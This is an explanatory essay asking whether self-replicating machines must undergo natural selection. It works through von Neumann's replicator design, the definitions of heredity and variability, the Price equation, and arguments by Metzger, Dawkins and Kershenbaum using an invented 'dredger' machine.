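# Must Artificial Self-Replicators Evolve? Natural Selection and Error-Free Copying

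## Self-replicating machines and the conditions for natural selection

A self-replicator is a system that causes more systems like itself to be made, and these can do the same. Bacteria and some computer programs are self-replicators. Machines that gather raw materials and build complete copies of themselves are further off. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) found that the hardware work was mostly at the stage of concepts and prototypes.

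Natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because heritable differences affect survival or reproduction. A machine or program that can copy itself would not necessarily undergo natural selection, because replication alone does not guarantee all the necessary conditions. Many writers nevertheless assume that any such machine or program would undergo it, as living things do.

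Taylor and Dorin trace talk of machines that reproduce back to the late 1600s, when philosophers were arguing over René Descartes's view that animals are machines. The idea that such machines might also evolve came only after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The writer Samuel Butler and the economist Alfred Marshall both took it up within a decade. Engineers still separate the two ideas. Those who want a self-replicator as a cheap factory usually regard evolution as a danger to design out, while many researchers in artificial life want the machines to evolve.

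### Where the copying machinery sits

Taylor and Dorin point out that no system is truly self-reproducing, because a structure yields copies only in a suitable environment. The environment's share of the work varies widely, from a molecule that its surroundings copy, to a program that a computer copies, to a machine that builds its own successor.

Enzymes in the cell do nearly all the work of copying a strand of DNA. Marletto (2015), in *Constructor theory of life*, a paper on what physics must permit for life to be possible, so allows a replicator to use a copier outside itself. For a short strand of RNA, the copier may be just ordinary chemistry. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry, in *The evolution of replicators*, describes small synthetic molecules that are copied this way, the first from 1986. Two building blocks line up along the molecule and join to form a copy of it. The strands have to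 be short because long ones would cling together and never separate to be copied again.

Each program in Tierra, a virtual world of self-copying programs, contains a loop that copies it into fresh memory. In *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, Tim Taylor explains that the program carries its copier and the code for whatever else it does, while the operating system supplies the interpreter and the control. A copying error can therefore change a program's copying loop, but the rules for interpreting programs are the same for all of them and cannot evolve.

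A machine that builds its successor must contain the interpreter and the copier, and make new ones for every offspring. Marletto reserves the term "self-reproducer" for such a machine, which may rely only on itself, raw materials and the laws of physics.

### Von Neumann's design

The standard account of how a machine could replicate itself comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who gave it in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, and again at the University of Illinois in 1949. He imagined a machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, including girders, muscles, switches, welding organs and cutting organs.

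One option was a machine tool that examines any object, lists its parts and their connections, and builds another. If the tool examines itself, the result is close to self-reproduction. Von Neumann preferred to start from a written description because a linear chain of symbols is easy to copy, while the parts of a machine connect in all directions, which makes it hard to track which ones are already listed. A description also stays still, whereas a working machine, he remarked, moves and reacts while something inspects it.

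The design has a constructor, A, which takes the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from loose parts. It has a copier, B, which makes further copies of any description. A controller, C, sets A and B going in the right order, then ties their products together and cuts them loose from the parent. Last comes the description itself, a chain of parts that works like punched tape. These are the machine's instructions, the counterpart of a genome. In the 1949 version one round goes as follows:

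1. C activates B, which turns φ(X) into fresh copies of φ(X).
2. C activates A, which uses up one of the copies as it builds X.
3. C ties a remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The machine described so far makes any machine X from its description. It replicates itself when X is A + B + C, because it then releases another A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, which is a machine of the same kind as itself. This is not circular, because A and B work on any description, so von Neumann could define them before choosing which machine to describe.

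The number of copies made in step 1 determines whether the parent can reproduce again. Von Neumann's copier, B, consumes the original and produces two copies. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that construction uses up one copy and the offspring takes the other, so the parent has no instructions left and the number of working replicators stays the same. If B makes three copies, the parent keeps one and the population doubles. In the 1948 version, the parent keeps its instructions because the machine builds first and then copies the original, which stays in place.

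The machine therefore uses its instructions twice. The constructor does what each symbol specifies, while the copier reproduces the symbols in order without interpreting them. If the constructor had to build the whole offspring, including its instructions, the instructions would have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Copying the instructions without interpreting them avoids this regress. It also lets a copier of fixed size handle instructions of any length, including those for a machine more elaborate than the parent. As Marletto notes, cells have the same arrangement, with ribosomes using the DNA sequence to build proteins and other enzymes copying it unit by unit.

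### Which errors reach the offspring

A small invented machine makes it easier to follow what happens when something goes wrong. Call it the dredger. It sits on the bed of a pond full of loose parts and carries a tape of twelve binary digits. The first nine specify its constructor, copier and controller. The last three specify a scoop, which shovels in parts. In von Neumann's notation the scoop is D, an extra device with no role in reading or copying the tape. (Twelve digits is absurdly few. Von Neumann guessed that a machine able to build others as complex as itself would need millions of parts. When Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, as a pattern on a computer grid, its tape ran to 145,315 cells.)

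Suppose the scoop digits are 010, which specify a shallow scoop, and a stone bends the scoop. The dredger works more slowly from then on, but its offspring have straight scoops, because its constructor works from the tape and does not measure the parent's body. Marletto makes the general point that construction errors do not propagate, since the new body follows the recipe and not the old body. Damage to the constructor, copier or controller is more serious for the dredger. Von Neumann expected that a random change to one of these parts would usually stop the dredger from making a complete copy of itself, in which case no descendant inherits the damage. But if a damaged copier keeps running and writes wrong digits, the tape changes and descendants inherit the errors.

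Suppose the last digit of the tape flips, changing 010 to 011, the code for a deep scoop. The constructor builds a deep scoop from this tape, and the copier copies 011 unchanged, so every later descendant has a deep scoop, barring another error. Von Neumann considered this the normal pattern of an inheritable mutation. A flip among the first nine digits is also copied into the offspring's tape, but it gives the offspring a faulty constructor, copier or controller. He expected such offspring to be sterile, which would end the line.

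Whether an error is inherited also depends on which copy of the tape contains it, because a change in this design is heritable only if it is on a tape that a later copier will copy. If the wrong digit is only in the copy that the constructor uses up, the offspring has a deep scoop but a correct tape, and its own offspring go back to shallow scoops. If the wrong digit is only in the copy that travels with the offspring, that offspring looks normal and the deep scoop first appears in the next generation.

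Copying fidelity is the probability that a copy of the whole instruction tape matches the original. A copier that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a fidelity of about 89% for a twelve-digit tape.

### What a unit of evolution needs

The biologist John Maynard Smith used the term "unit of evolution" for any entity with multiplication, heredity and variability. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, a paper on selection among patterns in the brain, adds that natural selection also requires the units to differ in fitness. Fitness is the expected number of offspring of a type, usually stated relative to the population average. *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem* states this requirement more explicitly, saying that the hereditary traits themselves must influence fitness.

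Multiplication means that one unit gives rise to more than one. In *A New Replicator*, Zachar and Szathmáry (2010) require an input of matter, offspring functionally equivalent to the parent, and more units at the end of a cycle than at the start, produced faster than they decay. Dividing a glass of water in half does not qualify, because there is no more water than before. A dredger whose copier destroys the original tape and makes only two new ones does not qualify either.

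Heredity means that offspring resemble their parents in the respects in which the parents differ from one another. Zachar and Szathmáry quote a more precise test from an earlier book: if an A gives rise to two As, then a B put in its place must give rise to two Bs. Fire spreads readily but fails this test because, as Maynard Smith observed, its colour, shape and temperature depend on the conditions where it burns, not on whether a match or a burner lit it.

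Variability is the capacity to give rise to new heritable variants. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* notes that mutation and recombination supply these variants in genetic evolution. Variation, by contrast, is a difference within a population at a given moment, as when some dredgers have a tape ending 010 and others a tape ending 011. It is heritable if offspring also show it. A pond stocked with both kinds of dredger has heritable variation but no variability if neither kind ever miscopies its tape. Another list of conditions, from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, requires variation, heredity and differential fitness; *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* applies it to non-living chemistry. If deep scoops speed up reproduction, the stocked pond meets Lewontin's conditions but lacks Maynard Smith's variability. Much disagreement about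 whether exact copiers "evolve" could come from this difference between the lists.

Heritable variation leads to natural selection only if it affects fitness. Taylor considers a molecule that its surroundings copy equally well whatever its sequence. Copying errors produce new sequences that later copies inherit, but no sequence has an advantage, so selection cannot act. The same would be true of a few digits added to the dredger's tape if its constructor skipped them. The digits could change over the generations, but only by chance.

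When the heritable differences do affect reproduction, the effect can be quick. In a worked case in *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, a population of four strings contains one 0111 and three 0101. After one generation, at the same population size, there are two of each, because the rarer string has the higher fitness. (The Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission, covers this case and every other.)

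If there is no variability and the pond starts with a single dredger whose copier never errs, it holds 1,048,576 dredgers after twenty doublings, all with the tape ending 010. Some sit among plentiful parts and have many offspring, while others break before they have any. These differences don't change the make-up of the population, because all the dredgers carry the same tape. Zachar and Szathmáry call such systems exact replicators and note that a gene with faultless proofreading would be one. In their view, exact replicators cannot evolve. A mixed population of them can still undergo selection, since a faster type may displace a slower one, but no new type will appear.

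Von Neumann might not have counted the exact dredger as self-reproducing. He was bothered by growing crystals, which reproduce themselves by any naive definition, though nobody wants to call them self-reproducing. One way to exclude them, he suggested, was to make the capacity for inheritable mutation part of the definition. Every self-reproducing machine can then mutate, but only because the definition requires it. Zachar and Szathmáry concede that where to draw the line is somewhat arbitrary, and they keep the wider sense, in which a replicator need not be able to vary. The wider sense is better for asking whether self-replicators must evolve, since the narrower one settles part of the answer in advance.

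### Limited and unlimited heredity

Among replicators that vary, some can take far more forms than others. In *From Replicators to Reproducers*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997) call heredity unlimited when a replicator can take indefinitely many forms, and argue that life depends on such replicators. In a later paper, Szathmáry defines heredity as limited if the possible types are fewer than the individuals in a realistic population, or about as many, and unlimited if the types far outnumber the individuals.

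The dredger has limited heredity. If its first nine digits tolerate no change, only the three scoop digits can vary, and they allow 2³ = 8 scoops. A pond of a thousand dredgers can hold all eight at once. After the best scoop has taken over, selection cannot improve on it unless the pond changes. In general, n kinds of symbol in k positions give nᵏ sequences. A tape with 300 scoop digits therefore has 2³⁰⁰ possibilities for the scoop, a 91-digit number, and no population could contain one of each.

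The order of the symbols accounts for nearly all of this variety. Szathmáry contrasts sequences with hypothetical replicators, such as droplets of mixed lipids, that could pass on only their composition. Such a replicator, with two ingredients in 300 places, could have at most 301 compositions.

Because the distinction depends on population size, it gives odd results in borderline cases. Zachar and Szathmáry count heredity as unlimited whenever the population is no larger than the number of possible types, so a pond with five dredgers and eight possible scoops would qualify. Requiring that types *far* outnumber individuals avoids this but makes the boundary vaguer.

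Von Neumann's copier can handle a tape of any length, so his design permits unlimited heredity. How many of the possible tapes would yield a working machine is a separate question about evolvability, the capacity to produce altered offspring that still replicate and sometimes do so better. A long tape also does not cause any of the possible variants to appear. If a dredger uses 300 digits to describe its scoop and its copier never errs, all its descendants will have the same scoop as the original.

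## The claim that every self-replicator must evolve

Written out in full, the argument that every self-replicator must evolve has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A self-replicator multiplies.
2. Its offspring resemble it, including in the ways it differs from others of its kind.
3. Copies sometimes differ from the original, and their own offspring inherit the difference.
4. Some of these differences affect survival or reproduction.
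5. All this continues for many generations.
6. So the population evolves by natural selection. In time it also builds up cumulative adaptation, meaning complex function that takes many rounds of new variation and selection.

The reasoning is sound, with some allowance for luck, since a single improved dredger may break before it has any offspring. But the premises may not hold for every self-replicator. Multiplication and resemblance more or less follow from the definition, but nothing in it makes copies differ. If anything, meeting premise 2 makes premise 3 harder to meet, because a copier that preserves existing differences better also makes fewer new ones. A dredger whose copier never errs satisfies premise 2 perfectly but fails premise 3.

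The best argument for premise 3 is that no physical copier is perfect. A cosmic ray can disrupt the copying of DNA, and presumably of a tape, and even a rare error has many chances to occur in a population that makes enough copies. These are good reasons to expect many self-replicators to evolve, but they don't show that every self-replicator must, including any whose builders set out to prevent evolution.

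The argument is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, quote a talk from about 1867 in which Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that makes others like itself. Its descendants, he wrote, "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances", and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. Natural selection would then be "in full operation". Marshall said only that the descendants *may* vary, but most of the early writers whom Taylor and Dorin survey thought that ever more intelligent machines would inevitably evolve. Only Karel Čapek engaged much with the idea that people might control how the machines reproduce. In his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the robots cannot make more robots without a formula that the factory keeps in a safe.

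### Metzger's comparison with gravitation

Perry Metzger stated the claim bluntly in a 2004 mailing-list post, *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*. He wrote that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravitation, and that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competing actors can pass on their characteristics. In another remark, he reasoned that evolution will not stop because the laws of physics and the rules of mathematics will not cease to apply. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes that remark in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, then argues that replication and competition are not enough for evolution.

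Metzger's conditions don't include variation. A pond of identical dredgers that copy themselves exactly meets both conditions once parts run short, but competition can't make one type more common than another because there is only one type.

When Yudkowsky pressed him on variation, Metzger answered that it "will arise with time" and that a little is enough to start with. That fairly describes organisms, but for a machine with a very accurate copier it assumes the point in dispute. He also suggested that individuals with different histories would differ enough for some to gain an advantage. Such differences matter to selection only if offspring inherit them, and a dredger that bends its scoop doesn't pass the bend on. But Taylor and Dorin point out that an engineer could have each parent copy the state of its control system, including everything it has learned, directly into its offspring,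 and Metzger's suggestion would work for machines of that kind.

He is right that small advantages compound over generations, which he called the "compound interest effect", but an advantage can compound only once some dredger has it. If one dredger in ten thousand has a deep scoop, and deep scoops give 1% more offspring per generation, deep-scooped dredgers will outnumber the others by about two to one after a thousand generations.

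Metzger was less convincing on death and time. Yudkowsky had said that selection needs frequent deaths to free up resources, and Metzger replied that many single-celled species have no fixed life span and still evolve. But a cell that does not age can still starve or be eaten. Metzger also argued that a few generations can be enough, citing Russian experiments in which breeders domesticated wild animals within about a dozen. But breeders work that fast by choosing among animals that already differ, which they could not do with a herd of exact copies.

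Metzger also expected future entities to design their descendants rather than rely on blind mutation. This makes his prediction easier to defend, since designers who keep changing their designs will keep producing variation. The current debate is about AI systems that help design their successors. But a prediction about designers gives no reason to think that a machine that only copies itself will come to vary.

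### Selection in any material

Universal Darwinism is a more careful line of thought, which holds that natural selection does not depend on what the replicators are made of. Richard Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, asked what might be true of life everywhere, whatever its chemistry. He bet on the principle that "all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities". Even if all life evolves this way, it doesn't follow that all replicators evolve.

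Dawkins was not consistent about replicators in general. He wrote that new kinds would almost inevitably become the basis of evolution "provided certain other conditions are met". Later in the chapter, he omitted the proviso and wrote that whenever a new kind of replicator can copy itself, it will tend to take over and start its own kind of evolution. A reader who remembers only the later passage will come away thinking that every self-replicator must evolve. In a note to the 1989 edition he was careful again, and claimed almost limitless power for "slightly inaccurate" self-replicators, given enough generations, which leaves out perfectly accurate ones.

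Dawkins worried that his proposed new replicators, memes, might be copied too inaccurately. Memes are units of culture such as tunes and ideas, and he admitted to being on "shaky ground" because people alter ideas so much as they pass them on. Researchers on the origin of life also deal with inaccurate copying. Marletto argues that natural selection can start without accurate self-reproducers, since short strands of RNA that copy poorly would be enough. Neither discussion deals with copying that is too accurate, which is the case that matters for engineered machines.

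The philosopher Daniel Dennett says that evolution will occur "whenever and wherever" there is replication, variation and differential fitness. He regards this process as an algorithm, a mindless procedure with guaranteed results. The psychologist Susan Blackmore similarly writes that "evolution is inevitable" if information is copied with variation and selection. Stephen Talbott (2019) quotes both in *Let's Not Begin With Natural Selection*, a critique of the whole tradition. More recently, Ata Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, a proposal to grow machine intelligence through evolution, cites Dawkins and Dennett for the view that selection is a universal algorithm, able to run on anything that supports variation, selection and retention.

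A little algebra shows why the material makes no difference. Let a fraction *p* of the dredgers have deep scoops and the rest shallow ones. Deep-scooped dredgers have *w*₁ offspring on average, shallow-scooped ones have *w*₂, and the average over the whole pond is *w̄*. If every offspring has its parent's kind of scoop, the fraction with deep scoops changes in one generation by

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂) / *w̄*

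If 10% of the replicators in the pond are deep-scooped, with *w*₁ = 1.2 and *w*₂ = 1, their fraction rises to about 11.8%. The formula applies equally to bacteria and programs because it does not depend on whether a replicator is made of metal, DNA or computer memory. But Δ*p* is zero if *w*₁ = *w*₂ or if the pond contains only one type (*p* is 0 or 1).

Independence from material therefore proves only that anything which meets the conditions will evolve. This answers the objection that machines can't evolve because they are not alive, but it leaves open whether a given machine meets the conditions. Dennett's comparison with an algorithm illustrates the point. A sorting procedure works on cards, names or numbers, but it leaves a deck of identical cards unchanged. Blackmore's word "inevitable" means that evolution follows logically once the conditions are met, not that every self-replicator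 must meet them.

Advocates of the general view point to variation they can observe or add it by design, rather than deducing it from replication. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives ten examples of Darwinism outside biology, including legal systems, which have different rules, and languages, which have different sounds and grammars. Anyone can observe these differences without deducing them from the fact that laws and languages are passed on. Zare wants a population of computational units to evolve, and so includes random mutation of their structure in the design, which would be unnecessary if replication alone guaranteed variation.

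Talbott also objects to the claim. He compares the bare logic of selection to a recipe whose admirers never ask where the ingredients came from, and he would put a question mark after the word "vary" in Darwin's statement of the theory. He calls it "flatly false" that a population must evolve if its members differ in heritable ways that affect reproduction, because such differences do not guarantee new species. This seems to be a disagreement about the word "evolve", since the make-up of such a population does tend to change. His question about variation is still a good one, even for readers who do not share his view that organisms have an immaterial principle of unity. Observation shows that organisms vary, but whether the copies of a machine that nobody has built yet would vary depends on its design.

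### Three meanings of "law"

Metzger treats evolution as a law when he compares it to gravitation. People in this debate use "law" to mean at least three different things.

Some laws of evolution are theorems, such as the formula for Δ*p*. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* mentions another, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's more precise version of Lewontin's conditions, which are sufficient for a trait to evolve by natural selection in a population with discrete generations. Metzger is right that the rules of mathematics will go on applying, whatever technology we build. But self-replicating machines can fail to meet a theorem's conditions without making it false, and the theorem then doesn't show that they must evolve.

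Other laws limit the size of populations, including populations of exact copies. After 81 doublings, the descendants of a single ten-pound machine would outweigh the Earth, so growth has to stop well before then. In a 1929 passage quoted by Taylor and Dorin, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined space colonies as globes that build more globes. He expected them to compete for sunlight and asteroid material until some colony left the solar system. Bernal assumed that the globes would come to differ, depending on their construction and their colonists. Identical globes would have faced the same shortage, but no type could have outcompeted another. These limits come closest to the gravity-like law Metzger wanted, since they apply to any population that keeps growing, but the scarcity they produce is only part of what natural selection needs.

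In life on Earth, mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and in the standard account offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Taylor and Dorin note that engineers need not follow either pattern, since they could direct mutations towards a chosen goal, let offspring inherit what parents have learned, or perhaps one day build machines that design their own improved successors. Computer viruses are an early example of how the biological pattern can mislead. Malicious programmers wrote them, but Dawkins recalled in 1989 that he had once supposed a harmful self-copying program would have to arise through an error in copying a legitimate one.

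Dawkins meant his principle about life to be more than a regularity, and argued that no known alternative to Darwinian selection could explain organised complexity even in principle. If he is right, his argument still concerns how complexity can arise without a designer, whereas a self-replicating machine built by engineers would get its complexity from people. Those people evolved, but that gives no reason to expect the machine to evolve.

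### "No reason to expect" a difference

Metzger ended his post by saying he saw "no reason to expect" the future to differ from the present in this respect. Many people who have never read him would probably say something similar. A more careful version of the argument is that every well-studied line of living things has evolved, so anyone who thinks a new kind of replicator will be an exception should explain why.

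It is reasonable to assume by default that a self-replicator will evolve. If someone found a machine of unknown design copying itself, it would be sensible to assume that its copies vary and that some variants spread faster. An engineer who claims that a copier never errs should have to show it, particularly if an error would be dangerous.

But a default is only what we should expect before we look at the design, and the claim is that evolution *must* happen. A sceptic can refute that claim with one possible self-replicator for which a premise fails. The sceptic doesn't have to prove that real machines will be like that, although anyone who predicts that real machines will not evolve also has a burden of proof. Metzger puts the whole burden of proof on the sceptic, even though his side makes a claim about every self-replicator.

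The track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Living things all copy themselves with broadly similar chemistry, so they are hardly independent tests of what any possible replicator would do. There is also a selection effect, because a line of exact copiers that arose on the early Earth would have stayed as simple as it began and could never have led to humans. We would therefore descend from replicators that vary even if exact copiers were possible. Talbott makes a related point about how people learned that species change. They had long known that organisms varied and that defective ones tended to die out, but they thought this kept species as they were. In his view, they changed their minds mainly because of the fossil record, and self-replicating machines have no such record.

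Machines might also differ from organisms because their builders can choose how accurate the copying is, so the argument has to consider particular designs and numbers. The first number to estimate is how many undetected changes to expect over the population's whole history. Suppose, for illustration, that a population makes 10²⁰ copies in all. If one copy in 10⁹ contains an undetected change, there will be about 10¹¹ altered copies. If the rate is one in 10³⁰, the expected number is 10⁻¹⁰, and there will almost certainly be none. Whether the population evolves would also depend on how many altered copies still work, whether any of them reproduce faster, how many generations pass before the parts run out, and whether anything other than the instructions can carry a difference to the offspring.

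The strong claim would gain support from a proof that physics sets a minimum error rate high enough to matter in any population that could exist. Such a proof would establish premise 3 for every machine, but Metzger does not offer one. Premises 4 and 5 would still need their own support, because errors that always stop the machine from working, or that appear just as the last parts run out, would lead to little adaptation.

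### Robot crabs and designed offspring

In *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum (2021) takes a position between the two sides. He concedes that designed life could do without random mutation, but thinks that many of the principles biologists use to understand life on Earth would still apply to it.

One of his examples is *Crabs on the Island*, a 1959 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov. An engineer, Cookling, takes the narrator, Bud, to a barren island, where they leave heaps of iron, copper and zinc. Cookling says he has come "to test Darwin's theory" and unpacks a solar-powered metal crab that weighs less than ten pounds. *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (Schlock Value, 2021) retells the rest of the story. The crab builds others, which build more, and they soon run short of metal. Cookling hopes to turn the crabs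 into a weapon and knows that his first design could be improved, so he sets them against one another. No crab is exactly like its parent, so new types appear. Small, quick crabs that save weight by having no batteries dominate for a day, but they stop moving after dark and bigger crabs take them apart. The crabs eventually kill Cookling for the metal in his teeth.

Dneprov's crabs meet all the argument's conditions. They copy themselves inexactly, and because they eat one another, metal keeps becoming available for new crabs long after the heaps are gone. If they had copied themselves exactly, they would still have stripped the island, and they might still have fought over the scraps if they were originally designed to fight. But the last crab would have been the same as the first, and no line of crabs without batteries would have appeared and died out. Kershenbaum remarks that we rely on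 natural selection to keep such crabs in check, because something will evolve to eat them. Exact copying would prevent that, at least among the crabs themselves.

Kershenbaum then imagines an intelligent probe that lands on a planet and builds more probes. He argues that random mutation is useful only because evolution has no foresight, so a parent that knows what it wants would try to make every daughter exactly as planned. It might still plan for them to differ, making one that swims and another that flies, and the swimmer might build one probe for deep water and one for shallow. Over time the planet would fill with different kinds of machine, none of them the result of a copying error.

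He allows that natural selection might not be operating in such a community, but on the definition used here it could be. If the swimmer's descendants are mostly swimmers and they multiply faster than the fliers, the make-up of the population changes because of a heritable difference. This is selection even if a parent chose the variation. But if every probe designed its daughters afresh for their destination, a probe's form would depend on where it was sent and hardly at all on its parent, much as a fire depends on what it is burning. Selection would then have little heritable variation to act on. The designer also decides whether designed life diversifies, since a probe that needs only one kind of daughter can go on making that kind.

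Foresight may help a designer find the best compromise, but no design would remove the trade-offs. A battery adds weight to a crab, and a crab without one stops at night. Kershenbaum thinks these trade-offs make it unlikely that artificial creatures would design themselves to live forever. He is less clear about mutation. He supposes for the sake of argument that a very intelligent parent could copy with complete accuracy, but later lists mutation among the things that intelligence alone cannot eliminate.

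He also expects game theory to constrain even superintelligent machines, because they would be competing with others like themselves, and "if exploitation pays, exploitation will happen". Whether it happens depends on how an exploiter could arise. In Dawkins's biological version, a population of "doves", animals that back down from fights, might be better for every member, but natural selection will not preserve it, because an aggressive "hawk" that appears among them does better still. A hawk can arise in nature by mutation, but copying will not produce one if every machine is an exact copy of a dove whose instructions would never make it fight. A hawk could still appear if a parent machine designed one, or if someone else released a different machine into the same territory.

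## How much selection remains when copies are exact

If someone releases a second type of machine into the same territory, selection can begin without any copying errors, as long as the two types multiply at different rates. The Price equation shows how far that selection can go.

### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives George Price's equation from definitions alone. Suppose each parent *i* has a measurable trait *z*ᵢ, such as the depth of its scoop, and makes up a share *q*ᵢ of the population. The average trait is *z̄* = Σ*q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ.

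1. Let *v*ᵢ be the parent's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring *w*ᵢ divided by the population average *w̄*. Its offspring then make up a share *q*ᵢ*v*ᵢ of the next generation. These shares add up to 1, so the average of *v* is 1.
2. Offspring may differ from their parent, so write their average trait as *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ.
3. The average trait in the next generation is Σ*q*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ).
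4. Subtracting the old average gives Δ*z̄* = (Σ*q*ᵢ*v*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − *z̄*) + Σ*q*ᵢ*v*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ.
5. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Since *v* averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of *v* and *z*.

Writing E for an average over all the parents, the result is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*v*, *z*) + E(*v*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if parents with a high value of the trait tend to have more offspring. The other part, the transmission term, measures how much offspring differ from their own parents, with more weight on parents that have many offspring.

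The selection and transmission terms can cancel. In an example from Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, two large and two small individuals reproduce. The large ones have more offspring, but one of those offspring is small, so the next generation again has two of each. If large is scored as 2 and small as 1, and the large pair have three of the four offspring, the selection term is +0.25 and the transmission term is −0.25.

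If copying is exact, every Δ*z*ᵢ is zero and the transmission term disappears. The total change then equals the covariance, a special case that *The Price Equation Program* describes as widely used in the study of natural selection. In Godfrey-Smith's example, the average would rise from 1.5 to 1.75 instead of staying the same. Exact copying makes selection more effective from one generation to the next because no copying errors offset it.

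This applies only to traits that the instructions fix. Suppose stones bend the scoops of 10% of the dredgers in every generation, and a dredger with a bent scoop has half as many offspring as one with a straight scoop. Only about 5% of the next generation then have a bent parent, so the selection term is about −0.05. But all the offspring start with straight scoops, and stones bend 10% of them regardless of their parents. The transmission term is about +0.05, and the share of bent scoops stays at 10%. Because the bend is not heritable, this is not natural selection.

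When all members are identical, the selection term is zero too. Gardner explains that this term equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line relating fitness to the trait. If all the tapes are the same, that variance is zero, however many offspring each dredger happens to have.

Some critics dismiss the equation as empty because it is true by definition. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner agrees that it makes no predictions, but replies that a child learning football does need to know how a team wins. The equation can't predict whether a machine's copies will vary, but we can use it to work out how much selection remains if they don't.

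### Why selection runs down

Fitness is itself a trait, so it can take the place of *z* in the Price equation. If copying is exact and each type's fitness stays the same from one generation to the next, the transmission term is zero and

Δ*w̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *w*) = Var(*w*)/*w̄*

The second step works because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. This is a discrete form of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Harris (2026) derives it this way in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, before building a different model for AI systems that design their successors. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. The average stops rising when all members have the same fitness, which Harris notes is the highest in the original population.

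Without new variation, selection therefore uses up the differences it depends on. Average fitness rises because the members differ in fitness, but they differ less as the fitter types take over. In organisms, mutation keeps adding variance, but most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. The transmission term is therefore usually negative, and a population tends to settle where selection and mutation balance. Exact copiers avoid these harmful mutations, so they can settle on the best type they started with and keep it indefinitely, but they can't produce a better one.

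The assumption that each type's fitness stays the same matters. If someone releases a few hawks among doves, the hawks will spread, and average fitness may end up lower than when there were only doves. But even then the population's make-up stops changing, apart from chance, once only one type is left or the remaining types do equally well.

### A faster type among exact copiers

A hypothetical, very large pond holds a constant number of dredgers, and each generation replaces the last. At the start, 99% have shallow scoops and 1% have deep ones. Dredgers with deep scoops have 1.1 times as many offspring as those with shallow scoops, and every copy is exact.

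The ratio of deep scoops to shallow ones is 1 to 99 at first and grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. After about 48 generations it has grown 99-fold, and the two types are equally common. Over another 48 generations it grows 99-fold again, so about 99% of the dredgers have deep scoops. The table sets the fitness of a shallow-scooped dredger at 1.

| Generation | Share with deep scoops | Average fitness | Gain over the next generation |
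|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.001 | 0.0001 |
| 24 | 9% | 1.009 | 0.0008 |
| 48 | 49% | 1.049 | 0.0024 |
| 72 | 91% | 1.091 | 0.0008 |
| 96 | 99% | 1.099 | 0.0001 |

Average fitness rises fastest near the middle, when the two types are about equally common and the variance is highest. After generation 96, the last shallow-scooped dredgers keep dwindling, but average fitness can rise by only another 0.001, after which it stays constant.

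Average fitness stays at 1 for 96 generations in a pond stocked only with shallow-scooped dredgers, and at 1.1 in a pond stocked only with deep-scooped ones. In the mixed pond, average fitness takes 96 generations to rise almost to 1.1, the level at which the all-deep pond started.

A type that starts out rarer takes longer to spread. According to Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, a single mutant with a fitness advantage *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. Most such mutants never spread, because they disappear by bad luck while still rare. A mutant's chance of spreading is roughly twice its advantage, or 6% here. Luck matters much less in the pond, where 1% of a very large population already has deep scoops.

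### Sorting and cumulative adaptation

Selection in the mixed pond sorts only the types that were present at the start. Cumulative adaptation needs new variants to arise among the winners, so that selection can act again.

Lewontin made a similar distinction in a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that his three principles of variation, heredity and differential reproduction are enough for evolutionary change, but that the available variation limits how far it can go. To explain the long-term evolution of quite new forms, he added a fourth principle, that new heritable variation constantly occurs. This brings his list close to Maynard Smith's.

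A laboratory experiment on RNA seems to have involved both selection among existing variants and new mutation. According to *Chapter 17 Notes*, the notes to an evolution textbook, the successful molecules carried seven changes, a combination very unlikely to have existed in the original population. Four of the changes spread quickly, so molecules with those four were probably there from the start. The other three arose by mutation in their descendants. If copying had been exact, the population would presumably have stopped at four changes.

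Early in the twentieth century, the botanist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve", because something else has to produce a change before selection can keep it. Godfrey-Smith thinks this understates selection's role. Suppose an eye needs one more mutation, which works only in organisms that already have the other genes for an eye. If selection has made those organisms common, the mutation has many more chances to occur in one of them.

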